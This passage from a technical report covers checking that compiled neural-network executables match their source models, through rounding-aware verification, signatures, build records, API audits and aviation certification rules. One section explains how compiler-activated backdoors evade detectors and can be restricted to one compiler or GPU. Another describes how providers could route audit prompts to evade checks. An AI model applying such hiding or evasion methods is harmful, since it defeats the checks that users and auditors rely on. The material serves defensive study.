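| Network | Exact arithmetic assumed | With rounding bound | With rounding bound and measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
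| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| HIGGS | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |

The HIGGS network has five hidden layers of 1,024 neurons and about 4.2 million weights. Each check took 2 to 16 milliseconds on a laptop. The large loss on CIFAR-10 comes mainly from the task, because its inputs are large relative to the permitted change. A network with the same architecture for handwritten characters lost only 1.2 percentage points.

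Allowing for rounding can lose many more proofs than this. Murray compared his method with ERAN, an older verifier that also allows for rounding in the executable. On the digit network, ERAN could still prove 99.6% of the results it could prove in exact arithmetic. On the other four image networks, it could still prove between 1.3% and 70%, even though the test left out part of the rounding error. In 16-bit arithmetic, neither tool could certify anything.

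The method so far covers only fully connected networks, and Murray assumes that the executable rounds after every operation under IEEE 754. He ran the networks one operation at a time on a CPU. He leaves fused operators and hardware-specific kernels, which make up most of a TensorRT engine, to future work. His certifier is an ordinary Python program, and the machine-checked proofs cover its mathematics but not its code.

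### Fixing the order of operations

If the verifier and the executable use the same precision and order of additions, outward-rounded intervals are enough for the proof to hold for the executable. Jia and Rinard therefore ask developers of verifiers to state exactly which implementations their results cover. For a closed library, someone first has to discover the order of additions. *TAO* (2025) mentions FPRev, a tool that reverse-engineers this order. With TensorRT, the engineer would have to repeat the analysis after each build.

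The alternative is to prescribe an order and write kernels that follow it. These kernels run slower and take more engineering work, as happened with the batch-invariant kernels for language models. *TAO* keeps the fast kernels and accepts each operator's result if it falls within a tolerance. It combines bounds based on IEEE 754 with percentiles of measured errors. This can expose a wrong result after a run, but errors can exceed a percentile, so a robustness proof for all inputs can't rely on it.

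### Integer-only networks

Integer addition gives the same result in any order, as long as no sum exceeds the format's range. *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks* (Mistry, Saha and Biswas) translates networks for integer-only processors into an optimisation problem that reproduces their arithmetic bit for bit.

*Binarized networks* go further and restrict every weight and activation to two values, so standard integer-programming or logic solvers can check their robustness. Kim and Luedtke (2025), in *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem*, improve the integer-programming method so that it can handle larger input changes within a time limit. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (2025) uses a logic solver and, with each answer, produces a proof that a separate program can check. Such proofs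 are valuable because verifiers have repeatedly given wrong answers in their annual competition. According to the paper, however, bound-propagation methods scale to much larger and more general networks.

Developers can't get these benefits just by building an 8-bit engine with TensorRT. Such an engine can also contain floating-point numbers, as in NVIDIA's sample entry, so part of the arithmetic can still depend on rounding. The verifier also needs the converted network. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) points out that conversion after training typically involves more than rounding the weights, for example rescaling them first. A verifier that only rounds the source model's weights may therefore check a different network from the deployed one.

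### Verifying the generated C code

A developer can also translate the network into C and verify the C program. Unlike an ONNX file, C code specifies the order of the additions. Engineers can also check it with *software verifiers*, which check ordinary programs and can model floating-point numbers bit by bit.

Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give an example of what such tools can reveal. The SoftSign function, x/(1 + |x|), always increases with *x* in exact arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic it can decrease, which a verifier that assumes exact arithmetic would miss. An input of 15 gives 0.9375, but an input of 15.0000029 gives 0.93749994.

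The team tested eight software verifiers on 912 small C programs with known answers. The programs ranged from single mathematical functions to complete networks with up to 170,000 parameters. Each verifier had 15 minutes of processor time per program. On average, the verifiers gave the right answer for 11% of the programs and a wrong one for 3%, and reached no conclusion for the rest.

CBMC gave the most right answers, 371, but it also reported 121 faults that didn't exist. PeSCo reported ten faulty programs as safe, which is a more dangerous mistake. ESBMC, which Manino and colleagues help to develop, gave 162 right answers and no wrong ones, but it could rarely handle a complete network. In one family of 96 test cases it solved 16, all with networks of at most about 700 parameters. The 2025 version of ESBMC solved 231 programs but got ten wrong, and the 2026 version solved only 114 but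 got none wrong.

The C programs came from converters for microcontrollers, so these results don't apply to GPU engines. A proof about the C code holds on the device only if the compiler translates that code into machine code correctly. Mathematical functions such as the exponential are another weak point, because the C standard leaves details of their results to each library.

### Testing the engine without a proof

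Differential tests compare an engine with its source model, but engineers can also test the engine's robustness directly. *ProCerDCL* (2026) makes random changes to an input, runs the engine on the changed versions and derives a robustness guarantee that holds with a chosen probability. It reached a conclusion for all 100 inputs on one 8-bit TensorRT engine and for 99 of 100 on another.

This approach includes all the engine's rounding, known or unknown. But it covers only random changes, not every change, as strict robustness requires. This matters for security because an attacker looks for the rare harmful change, which random sampling can easily miss. A targeted attack on these same engines succeeded on 55.3% and 65.3% of 300 inputs.

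### What a proof establishes when the executable is unknown

A correct proof about the source model still shows that training did not produce a function that misclassifies any input in the verified region. If the executable misclassifies one anyway, the error must come from rounding, conversion, a bug or the surrounding software.

The proof can also apply to an unknown executable if its scores are close enough to the source model's. Suppose the verifier has proved a margin greater than *M* throughout the region, and that each of the executable's scores differs from the source model's by at most *d*. In the worst case, the winning score falls by *d* and another rises by *d*, so the class cannot change if *M* ≥ 2*d*. If *d* is 10⁻⁴, the tolerance Mukherjee and Cha used for their exports, an *M* of 0.0002 would be enough.

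The limit *d* has to hold for every input in the region, not just the tested ones. Rounding analysis can provide such a limit if the kernels follow known rules. For a closed engine, the limit remains an assumption, and a compiler bug or an unsuitable 8-bit conversion can cause an error that exceeds it by any amount.

Counterexamples are easier to transfer than proofs. If a verifier finds an input that the source model misclassifies, an engineer can run that input on the finished engine and see whether it fails too. Manino and colleagues did this for 208 properties that networks had violated in an earlier competition, and found that the generated C code also violated 206 of them. An engineer can't check a successful proof this way, because that would mean running every input in the region the proof covers.

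## Can tampering hide in the gap, and what do signatures and build records prove?

The rounding differences and compiler bugs described above were accidents, but an attacker who supplies a network can also exploit the gap between source model and executable. A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. A classifier with a backdoor might recognise traffic signs correctly until someone puts a certain sticker on one, and then report whatever class the attacker chose. Researchers have developed detectors for backdoors in trained networks, but a developer who runs them on the source model has not examined the executable that goes into the product.

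### Backdoors that appear only after compilation

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, produced networks whose triggers had no effect in the source model but worked in the compiled program. They used official, unmodified versions of PyTorch's compiler, TVM and ONNX Runtime, each on an Intel processor and an NVIDIA GPU. The main test covered six image classifiers, two for each of three datasets. In the table, trigger success is how often the network assigned images containing the trigger to the attacker's class.

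| Dataset | Success expected by chance | Trigger success before compilation | Trigger success after compilation | Same decision before and after, on normal images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 10% | 9.7–10.8% | 100% | 99.97–100% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 1% | 1.0–1.5% | 99.9–100% | 99.92–100% |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | 0.5% | 0.6–1.9% | 96.6–100% | 99.91–100% |

A developer who compared the two versions on normal images would not have noticed the tampering, because untouched networks agreed with their compiled versions about as often as manipulated ones did (99.94% to 100% for untouched networks). The manipulated networks were up to 3 percentage points less accurate than untouched ones, but a customer who receives only the manipulated network has no untouched one to compare it with.

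The researchers also tried TensorRT on one of the CIFAR-10 networks, and the trigger's success rate rose from 10.7% to 100%. In four text classifiers, it rose to 99% from starting rates between 1% and 19%.

They ran four detectors (Neural Cleanse, SCAn, MM-BD and STRIP) on the image networks before compilation. The manipulated networks looked much like untouched ones, while a conventional backdoor stood out. The source models contained no working backdoor, so in a sense the detectors' results were correct. To find the backdoor, someone would have to examine the compiled program. That is difficult with a closed engine because some detectors, including Neural Cleanse, need to calculate how the output responds to tiny changes in the input, and an inference engine normally doesn't provide this.

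Testing with a different compiler may not reveal a backdoor either. Some of the backdoors also worked with compilers they weren't designed for, but Chen and colleagues could restrict a backdoor to one combination of compiler and device. In one such network, the trigger worked 99.8% of the time with PyTorch's compiler on the GPU and only at chance level in the other five combinations. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026) reports that a manipulated model can give different predictions for the same input on different NVIDIA GPUs, with success rates above 90%, although some defences worked.

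Training three networks a little further reduced trigger success from about 100% to 24%, 18% and 5%, still above the 10%, 10% and 1% for untouched networks.

A company that inspects a third party's source model therefore can't conclude that its own executable is free of backdoors, however thorough the inspection. It has to test the executable as well, and the results apply only to that build on the type of GPU used in the test. But an ordinary differential test would probably miss a backdoor, because the test inputs are unlikely to contain the trigger.

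Chen and colleagues also compiled 100 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. They searched for altered images on which a model's two highest scores were almost tied. For 31 models, they found a pattern that made the compiled version disagree with the original in at least 80% of cases, even with random values in the rest of the image.

They call these patterns natural triggers, but nobody planted them, and the result doesn't mean that 31 popular models contain backdoors. It shows that a determined search can find inputs on which a model's decision is close enough for compilation to change it, similar to the flips Rane measured on ordinary photographs. The patterns were fairly large, so an attacker would need to control much of the image.

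### Engine files and ONNX files

A malicious engine file can do more harm than a backdoored network, which can only return wrong answers. NVIDIA warns that loading an engine from an untrusted source is equivalent to running untrusted native code on both the GPU and the host computer. The runtime sets up the file's kernels and plugins inside the application's process, without a sandbox to restrict what they can do, so a malicious engine could presumably read or change anything the application can.

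NVIDIA advises customers to load only engines that they built themselves or received over a trusted, authenticated channel, and never to load one from a user's upload or the public internet. It advises companies that serve several customers to build engines on a trusted machine and send them signed to the inference computers. TensorRT can load some engines from older versions, but NVIDIA stresses that this feature is for customers' own engines.

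ONNX files describe a computation and contain no compiled kernels, so they are safer to accept from strangers. According to the project's security assurance case (ONNX, 2026), reading, checking or converting a malicious file with the ONNX Python package should not corrupt memory or make the package read weights from outside the model's directory. The project does not promise to stop a file from using up all the memory or processor time. It also considers its reference implementation, which can run ONNX models, not yet safe for production use with untrusted inputs.

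The package's checker offers limited protection because it can accept a model with nodes that violate the ONNX specification, and it doesn't run automatically when an application loads a file. The assurance case also doesn't cover inference runtimes such as TensorRT, which process the same file afterwards.

Neither NVIDIA's warning nor the ONNX document covers what the network computes. A company that builds the engine itself from a stranger's ONNX file avoids the danger of foreign native code, but the backdoors of Chen and colleagues would work in exactly this situation.

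### Four claims about a deployed file

Different claims about a file need different kinds of evidence, and checking each claim can expose a different kind of tampering, but people often treat them as a single claim.

| Claim | Evidence | Tampering it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| This file is unaltered | Signature | Someone replaces an engine on a download server |
| This tool built this file from that model | Signed build record | An employee publishes an engine built from another model |
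| Anyone can rebuild this file bit for bit | Reproducible build | A compromised build machine adds code to the engine |
| This device is running this file | Hardware attestation | A server operator loads a different engine from the one agreed |

To sign a file, the publisher computes its hash, a short number that changes if even one bit of the file changes, and signs the hash with a private key. Anyone can then check the signature with the matching public key. A network usually consists of several files, such as weights and configuration, so the format described in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) lists the hash of every file and adds one signature for the whole list. OpenSSF is the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body.

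Signatures are the most mature of the four. In April 2025, Google (2025) announced the first stable version of a signing library developed with NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer. NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry's Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI).

Google presents the library as a way to verify that an application uses exactly the model its developers created. This is true if the application runs the signed files directly. With TensorRT, the application runs an engine, a different file with a different hash. In the earlier batch-normalisation example, the signed source file contains the weight 2 and the engine contains 6. The company can sign the engine too, and CoSAI asks for a new signature after every such change to a model. But this signature alone doesn't establish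 which source model the engine came from.

CoSAI recommends verifying the signature immediately before the application loads the file, because someone could alter the file on disk after the download. It also points out that signing does not guarantee a model's performance or robustness. An attacker can sign a backdoored network with a valid key, so customers have to decide whose signatures to trust.

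A build record, or *provenance*, identifies who built a file, by what process and from which inputs. The main standard is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), now at version 1.2. Level 1 requires a record, but anyone can forge it. At level 2, a hosted build platform signs the record, which protects against changes after the build. At level 3, the platform also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key away from the build steps, which makes tampering during the build difficult.

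For a TensorRT engine, a useful record would contain the hash of the ONNX file, the TensorRT version, the GPU model and driver, all the build settings, and the timing cache. SLSA requires the record to list the main input, but the other inputs only on a best-effort basis. An engine could therefore meet level 3 with a record that omits the timing cache, even though the cache can determine which kernels TensorRT chooses. The build platform would normally need the same GPU model as the product. If the driver compiles some kernels on the user's device, the record can't describe the resulting machine code because that code doesn't exist when the record is made.

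Even a complete build record would treat TensorRT as a single step. It would show which version built the engine but not how that version transformed the weights. SLSA also does not protect customers from a producer who intentionally makes malicious software.

SLSA is well established for ordinary software. The ONNX project, for example, requires a SLSA attestation for each release of its package. Build records for networks are less mature. In September 2025, CoSAI still described support for them as a goal for future releases of the OMS software.

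SPDX is an international standard for listing the components of a software product. An SPDX list for a 5G receiver could include the names and versions of TensorRT, cuDNN and the channel estimator. That would help a company find affected products after someone discovers a fault in cuDNN. SLSA compares such a list to the ingredients on a food label, and its own levels to the hygiene rules that make the label credible. CoSAI mentions SPDX as a possible format for the signed list of a model's files but prefers a simpler one.

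The Reproducible Builds project points out that most software reaches users in compiled form, with no way to check that it matches the published source code. If a build is reproducible, another person can repeat it from the same inputs and compare the two files bit for bit. A match is good evidence that the first build machine did not secretly add anything, provided the second machine is independent. An attacker who breaks into both machines in the same way could make them produce the same malicious file. According to SLSA, a matching rebuild also does not protect against malicious source code or dependencies.

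TensorRT makes this kind of check difficult. An independent builder could run NVIDIA's compiled tool on the same ONNX file without needing TensorRT's source code. But timing noise can lead the two builds to use different kernels, and the files may differ even if the kernels are the same. A perfect match would also leave TensorRT itself unexamined, because both builders would rely on the same closed program.

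SLSA version 1.2 treats reproducible builds as optional and lists them among early ideas for a future fourth level. In 2026, a company would have to demonstrate for its own network that the inference engine can be rebuilt bit for bit.

**Hardware attestation.** A chip that supports attestation has a secret key installed at the factory. It hashes certain software at startup and signs the hashes on request. A customer can then check remotely that a genuine chip has loaded the expected software.

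An attestation report covers only what the system has measured. A GPU's report on its own firmware does not identify the engine in its memory. Software on the host would have to hash the engine before loading it, and the customer would need evidence that this software is trustworthy too. NVIDIA has offered attestation on some of its data-centre GPUs since the H100, but connecting it to the earlier evidence takes further work. In 2025, CoSAI listed combining model signing with confidential computing, which relies on attestation, as a subject for future research.

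### Why none of the four proves semantics preservation

Suppose a company's compiler has the softmax bug described earlier, so that the compiled program returns 1 where the source model returns 0, and the company signs this program. Its build platform signs an accurate record of the build, another company rebuilds the identical file, and the device attests that it is running that file. All four claims are true, but the program doesn't compute what the source model specifies. The backdoors of Chen and colleagues would pass these checks too, because the attacker doesn't tamper with the compiler or the engine.

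To establish semantics preservation, someone has to compare the source model's computation with the engine's, by testing or with an equivalence proof. Signatures are still useful because they tie the results to a particular file. An engineer who has tested one engine can make the device refuse any other, including the next build from the same source model.

CoSAI also allows signed claims about a model's properties, such as its score on a test. A company could sign a claim that an engine's outputs stayed within 10⁻⁴ of the source model's on 10,000 inputs. The signature would prove who made the claim, but customers would still have to judge whether it was true and whether 10,000 inputs were enough.

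### Checking a model behind an API

Many customers never receive a file, but send prompts to a provider's server through an API (an interface for other programs) and get text back. The provider can save money by quantizing the model or using a smaller one. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) reports that Gao and colleagues found deviations from the reference weights in a third of the Llama services they audited.

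A deviation can come from a bug rather than fraud. One bug at Anthropic went undetected for weeks and kept its models from choosing the most likely tokens, which sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites this incident as a reason for providers, too, to check their own servers.

Their main method requires the verifier to have the model's weights and the provider's *seed*, the number that determines the random choices in the text. For each possible next token, the server adds random noise to the model's score and picks the token with the highest total. The verifier can reproduce the noise from the seed. Suppose the verifier's totals are 5.00 for "Queens" and 4.98 for "New". If the provider returned "New", rounding might explain the 0.02 difference. If the provider returned a token with a total of 2.00, a different model or setting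 is a more likely explanation for the 3.00 difference.

With an honest provider, more than 98% of the tokens matched exactly. Karvonen and colleagues averaged the differences over many tokens and set the tolerance using results from honest servers with different GPUs and configurations. They measured detection by the *AUC*, which is 1 for a perfect test and 0.5 for guessing, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. At that rate, a customer who checks an honest provider once a day can expect three or four false alarms a year.

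The method detected 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens. Smaller changes, such as storing the intermediate results for earlier tokens in 8 bits, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. The main version of the method could not reliably detect a small change in temperature or a rare sampling bug for Qwen3-30B on a mixture of GPUs. When the provider and verifier used the same hardware and software, it could detect both within a few thousand tokens.

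The choice of tolerance again depends on someone's judgement. One honest implementation of Qwen3-30B deviated about as much as the version with 8-bit storage. Karvonen and colleagues left that implementation out when setting the tolerance, because including it would have made real changes harder to find. A customer could reasonably have accepted both the implementation and the 8-bit version.

If the provider also sends compressed copies of the network's internal values, two tokens are enough to detect 4-bit weights. But this method doesn't check how the provider chose the tokens, so a dishonest provider could write any text and then run the correct model on it to produce matching values.

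Tests that use only the returned text are weaker. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports that all its test prompts revealed 4-bit weights in a 4-billion-parameter model, but for smaller models the result depended on the prompt. *API-TAIL* (2026) warns that providers choose temperatures, hidden instructions and inference software, usually without documenting them. An auditor who compares a service with a single reference installation may mistake these choices for a substituted model.

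A provider can also send only some requests to a cheaper model. If it sends 5% of them there, an auditor who makes 20 requests has a 36% chance of never reaching that model. The provider might also recognise unusual test prompts and send them to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes this danger and proposes a test that is more robust to both tactics.

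These checks examine what the deployed program computes, whereas the four kinds of evidence concern files. Because the checks sample ordinary prompts, they would probably miss a backdoor that needs a rare trigger. Cryptographic proofs can show that a provider carried out a particular computation correctly without relying on samples, but they are currently far too slow for this purpose. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes about 44 minutes per token for a 7-billion-parameter model.

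## What do safety standards require of the step from model to executable?

Before an aviation authority approves airborne software, the developer has to show both how the program was developed and how it performed in tests. Most developers do this by following DO-178C, a 2011 standard published in Europe as ED-12C. The standard assumes that people write the program line by line from written requirements.

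DO-178C grades software by the harm a failure could cause. Level A covers failures that could bring down the aircraft, level B hazardous failures, level C major ones, and level D minor ones, such as a slight increase in the pilots' workload. The standard sets 71 objectives for level A and 26 for level D.

### From requirements to object code

At level C and above, developers refine each requirement until a programmer can write code from it without further information. DO-178C calls the original requirements high-level and the refined ones low-level. *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (Aravantinos and Diehl, 2018) describes a typical trace as just a comment above a function that gives the number of the requirement it fulfils. The links run in both directions. If no code refers to a requirement, somebody probably forgot to implement it. If a piece of code has no requirement, it may be superfluous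 or add a function nobody asked for.

The compiler then turns the source code into object code. Developers do not normally trace object code line by line, because they test the compiled program against the requirements. But at level A, they must separately verify any object code that they cannot trace directly to source statements. For example, a compiler may insert a check that an array index is within range, with a branch for when it is not. Tests that exercise every line and every decision in the source code may never take that branch.

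A developer who runs a network on TensorRT has no kernel source code to compare with the object code. The ONNX graph is the best available substitute, but TensorRT's inspector does not show which trained weights the engine's constants came from.

Level D requires tests of the executable against the high-level requirements, but it does not call for low-level requirements or traces to source code. A closed runtime can therefore meet level D far more easily than level C.

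### Tool qualification

Compilers, code generators and test tools can all contain faults. *Tool qualification* is evidence that a tool is reliable enough that its output need not be fully checked again. DO-178C requires it only if developers use a tool to replace, shorten or automate an activity that the standard demands, and do not verify the tool's output. Most compilers need no qualification, because developers test the compiled program anyway. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) similarly proposed that AI-based tools may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their output.

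A companion standard, DO-330, defines five qualification levels, of which level 1 is the strictest.

| Use of the tool | Example | Qualification level |
|---|---|---|
| Its output becomes part of the airborne software | Code generator | 1 for software level A, 2 for B, 3 for C, 4 for D |
| It checks the software, and developers omit other work because of the result | Proof tool that replaces some reviews | 4 for software levels A and B, 5 for C and D |
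| It checks the software and could miss an error | Program that compares test results | 5 |

TensorRT's builder belongs in the first row. A company that wanted to use engines at level C without checking them would need evidence for qualification level 3, including the tool's requirements, its design and the tests of its internal parts. Only NVIDIA can supply most of this evidence. Alternatively, the company could verify each engine, but it would again have to decide what the engine has to match and how closely.

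### The W-shaped process and the model description

The standards bodies EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States have been working since 2019 on guidance for aircraft systems that contain machine learning. EUROCAE will publish it as ED-324 and SAE as ARP6983. According to *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (2023), the draft's main objective for implementation is to preserve the trained model's semantics on the final hardware.

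Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. They refine requirements into code down the left side and test the results at each level up the right side. ED-324 joins two Vs into a W. In the first V, developers prepare data, train the network and verify it. In the second, developers turn the network into a program for the target hardware and verify the program.

In *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025), Valot, Fabre and colleagues at Airbus Helicopters and the French research centre ONERA explain the Machine Learning Model Description, the document between the two halves. It defines the operators, their connections, and the weights, but omits anything that matters only for training, such as the learning rate. It must be unambiguous so that the second team can use it as a complete specification. If the executable preserves the description's semantics,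 the second team need not repeat the verification from the first V.

EASA has published similar guidance in its concept papers on machine learning. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) reports that EASA expects the developer to document every transformation between training and use, and to demonstrate that none of them degrades the model's behaviour. If the hardware or software platform changes, the developer has to analyse which evidence is still valid, because the earlier certification does not automatically carry over. For a GPU, a new TensorRT version or driver would presumably trigger such an analysis.

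ED-324 and EASA's guidance both cover only software whose failure would have major or minor consequences. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first reject learned components at levels A and B, and accept only networks that finish training before they go into service. The check of untraceable object code required at level A therefore does not yet affect neural networks in Europe.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides case by case. Its first example was a Collins Aerospace function that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, using a compact neural network in place of an algorithm that needed much more computation. Collins chose a level D function and agreed with the FAA on what evidence would be acceptable for the network.

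The European documents are taking longer than expected. *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (2024) predicted that the first public version of ARP6983 would appear in the second quarter of 2025. In August 2025, EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft, and a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed ED-324 as a draft, due on 31 December 2026. A supporting document with use cases should follow in June 2027.

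EASA's guidance is also still changing. Its latest final concept paper dates from March 2024. EASA (2026) released a draft of the next issue in June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. The agency also proposed formal specifications in November 2025. In September 2026, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA had yet to answer the comments on those specifications, and that a second proposal would adapt them to individual areas of aviation. Until the rules are ready, the agency can set special conditions for individual projects.

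### A definition based on the model's requirements

Valot and colleagues reject two obvious ways to meet ED-324's objective as extreme. A developer could repeat the entire verification on the target device, or reverse-engineer the training framework and reproduce its arithmetic exactly. Reverse-engineering is very expensive, and the work applies to only one version of a framework that changes regularly.

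They propose a definition between these two. The first team verifies the source model against limits on one or more metrics, such as the average error on a test set. An executable preserves the semantics if it implements the model description and still meets every limit the source model met.

To show this, the two teams divide the work. For each metric, the first team requires the source model to meet a stricter limit than necessary, which leaves a margin. The second team then shows that the executable's outputs never differ from the source model's by more than a tolerance *ε*, chosen so that the margin covers the worst effect such a difference could have on the metric.

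Suppose the largest error on any test input must not exceed 0.10, and the source model's largest error is 0.07. If the executable's output differs from the source model's by at most *ε*, its error is at most 0.07 + *ε*. The limit therefore holds if

*ε* ≤ 0.10 − 0.07 = 0.03.

If the source model's largest error were already 0.10, *ε* would be zero and the executable would have to reproduce the outputs exactly.

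This gives engineers a reason for choosing a particular tolerance, which the usual comparisons between source model and engine lack. For instance, Mukherjee and Cha did not derive their limit of 10⁻⁴ from what their language models had to achieve. The second team also does not need the correct answers or the metrics, so it can run the comparison on any realistic inputs, including unlabelled ones.

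For classifiers, the method uses the scores from which the network picks the highest. As in the earlier argument for applying a proof to an unknown executable, a correct decision is safe only if the highest score exceeds every other score by more than 2*ε*. Suppose the source model classifies 93% of the test images correctly and the requirement is 90%. The team can then raise *ε* until only 90% of the images are both correct and safe.

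The definition alone is weaker than the term "semantics preservation" suggests. Rane's 8-bit version of ResNet-50 changed about 4% of decisions with hardly any loss of accuracy. If overall accuracy were the only metric and the limit allowed that loss, this version could count as preserving the semantics. It would probably fail the tolerance test, which has to treat every close decision as a possible error.

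### Four levels of precision

The size of the deviations depends on how much of the arithmetic the model description specifies. Valot and colleagues distinguish four levels of specification, each including the ones before it.

| Level | What the description specifies | What it still leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| SL0 | Mathematical functions on exact numbers | Number formats |
| SL1 | Number formats, and what happens when a result does not fit | Order of operations |
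| SL2 | Order of every elementary operation, and the approximations used for functions such as the exponential | Use of the hardware |
| SL3 | Which hardware units and registers hold and process the numbers, and how they round | Nothing that affects the result |

The difference between the first two levels matters when a number is too large for its data type. A signed 8-bit integer cannot hold 127 + 1, so one program may cap the result at 127 while another may wrap around to −128, although both implement the same addition. At SL2, the earlier disagreement between 2048 and 2050 cannot occur. SL3 also specifies whether the processor uses a fused multiply-add. If the source model and executable match at SL3, their outputs are identical to the last bit.

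Valot and colleagues use ONNX for their descriptions and place it roughly at SL0. Some operators lack critical details, and the format does not define what happens when a number is out of range. A working group on a safety profile for ONNX hopes to close that gap. TensorRT's strongly typed networks add information about number formats, which belongs to SL1. But TensorRT's builder sets the order of the additions when it picks kernels, so a customer cannot specify SL2 in advance or read it from the engine afterwards.

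A more detailed description makes smaller deviations possible, so the source model needs a smaller margin. However, the implementation is then slower or more expensive, as with the batch-invariant kernels for language models. Developers can use the tolerance to determine how much of this effort an application needs.

### Two helicopter networks

Valot and colleagues tested their method on two networks for helicopters. One estimates the aircraft's weight from 20 inputs recorded at 16 points in time, using three recurrent layers, which carry information from one point in time to the next. The other is a small fully connected network that estimates mechanical loads. Their test sets contained 4,288 and 2,000 samples, respectively.

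The target was an embedded PowerPC processor. For the load estimator, the team generated C code from the ONNX file with two open-source tools, onnx2c and ACETONE. Neither tool supports the weight estimator's recurrent layers, so the team rebuilt that network by hand in SCADE, a commercial design tool for safety-critical software, and generated C code from that version. The team also had to change the ONNX files before the code generators could process them.

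The team calculated a tolerance for each metric and applied the smallest. For the weight estimator, the maximum error would have allowed a deviation of 0.44, but the *coefficient of determination* (R²) allowed only 0.008. This metric measures how much of the variation in the true values a model explains:

R² = 1 − mean squared error / variance of the true values.

The limit was 0.83, and the source model scored 0.841. For the load estimator, the smallest tolerance was 0.015. For each number format, the table shows the largest deviation from the source model and the team's verdict. All versions except those in the first row ran in a modified ONNX Runtime on an Intel server.

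| Version | Weight estimator (tolerance 0.008) | Load estimator (tolerance 0.015) |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating-point, C code on the PowerPC | 0.0000007, passed | 0.0000007, passed |
| 16-bit floating-point | 0.003, passed | 0.002, passed |
| bfloat16 (16 bits with fewer significant digits) | 0.02, failed | 0.01, failed |
| 16-bit integer | 0.0004, passed | 0.002, passed |
| 14-bit integer | 0.002, passed | 0.01, failed |
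| 12-bit integer | 0.02, failed | 0.03, failed |
| 10-bit integer | 0.03, failed | 0.1, failed |

Two of the load estimator's failures are odd, because 0.01 is less than 0.015. The team may have cut off the remaining digits instead of rounding.

The 32-bit results are so far within the tolerances that no plausible mistake in setting the tolerances could affect them. But they come from small networks and readable C code, compiled without optimisation for an ordinary processor, and a GPU engine with fused layers and unknown kernels is a harder case.

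The comparison also covers only the tested inputs. None of the 4,288 samples exceeded the tolerance, which implies with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.07% of similar inputs would. Valot and colleagues say they used the test set for simplicity, and suggest that a model description could also state how often the executable may exceed the tolerance. They also say that EASA's objective for this step, which limits verification to the test set, may be insufficient.

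### An error in the squared-error formula

The R² tolerances depend on a formula for the mean squared error that does not hold in general. Let *d* be the source model's error on one input and *e* the executable's deviation from the source model on that input. The executable's squared error is

(d + e)² = d² + 2de + e².

Averaged over all inputs, the first term is the source model's mean squared error. The last is at most *ε*², because no deviation exceeds *ε*. For the middle term, the derivation in the paper's appendix assumes that the average of *d* × *e* is at most *ε* times the absolute value of the source model's *bias*, which is its average error. The executable's mean squared error could then rise by at most

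ε² + 2ε × |bias|.

But positive and negative errors that cancel in the bias may not cancel in the products. Take two inputs on which the source model errs by +1 and −1, and suppose the executable deviates from it by +0.1 and −0.1. The bias is zero, so the formula allows the mean squared error to rise by 0.1² = 0.01. The executable's errors are +1.1 and −1.1, so the mean squared error actually rises from 1 to 1.21. That rise of 0.21 is 21 times what the formula allows.

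The formula is correct if the deviations are uncorrelated with the source model's errors. That may be roughly true of rounding, but the derivation for the mean squared error does not include this condition, and some faults would violate it. For example, if a source model tends to underestimate large values and an integer format also caps them, both errors make the output too low.

Replacing the bias with the mean absolute error gives a formula that always holds:

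ε² + 2ε × mean absolute error.

In the example, the mean absolute error is 1 and the formula gives 0.01 + 0.2 = 0.21, exactly the actual rise.

The correction shrinks both tolerances. For the weight estimator, R² may fall by 0.011. The variance of the true values is about 0.031, judging by the published figures, so the mean squared error may rise by about 0.00035. This gives the published tolerance of 0.008 when calculated with the bias of 0.017, but only about 0.003 with the mean absolute error of 0.053. The 16-bit floating-point version had a largest deviation of 0.003, so it no longer clearly passes. For the load estimator, the tolerance falls from 0.015 to about 0.003, but every verdict in the table stays the same.

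The same step also affects the paper's formulas for the variance and the explained variance. It does not affect the limits on the maximum error, the mean absolute error or the bias, and the general method still works with the corrected formula.

### Cars and industrial equipment

ISO 26262, the main functional-safety standard for road vehicles, takes a similar approach to tools. The developer assesses whether a fault in the tool could introduce an error into the product or hide one, and how likely the rest of the process is to detect the error. If detection is very likely, the tool needs no qualification. A car maker could therefore try to justify using an unqualified TensorRT builder by testing every engine thoroughly, but would have to show that the tests would catch the kinds of error the builder can make.

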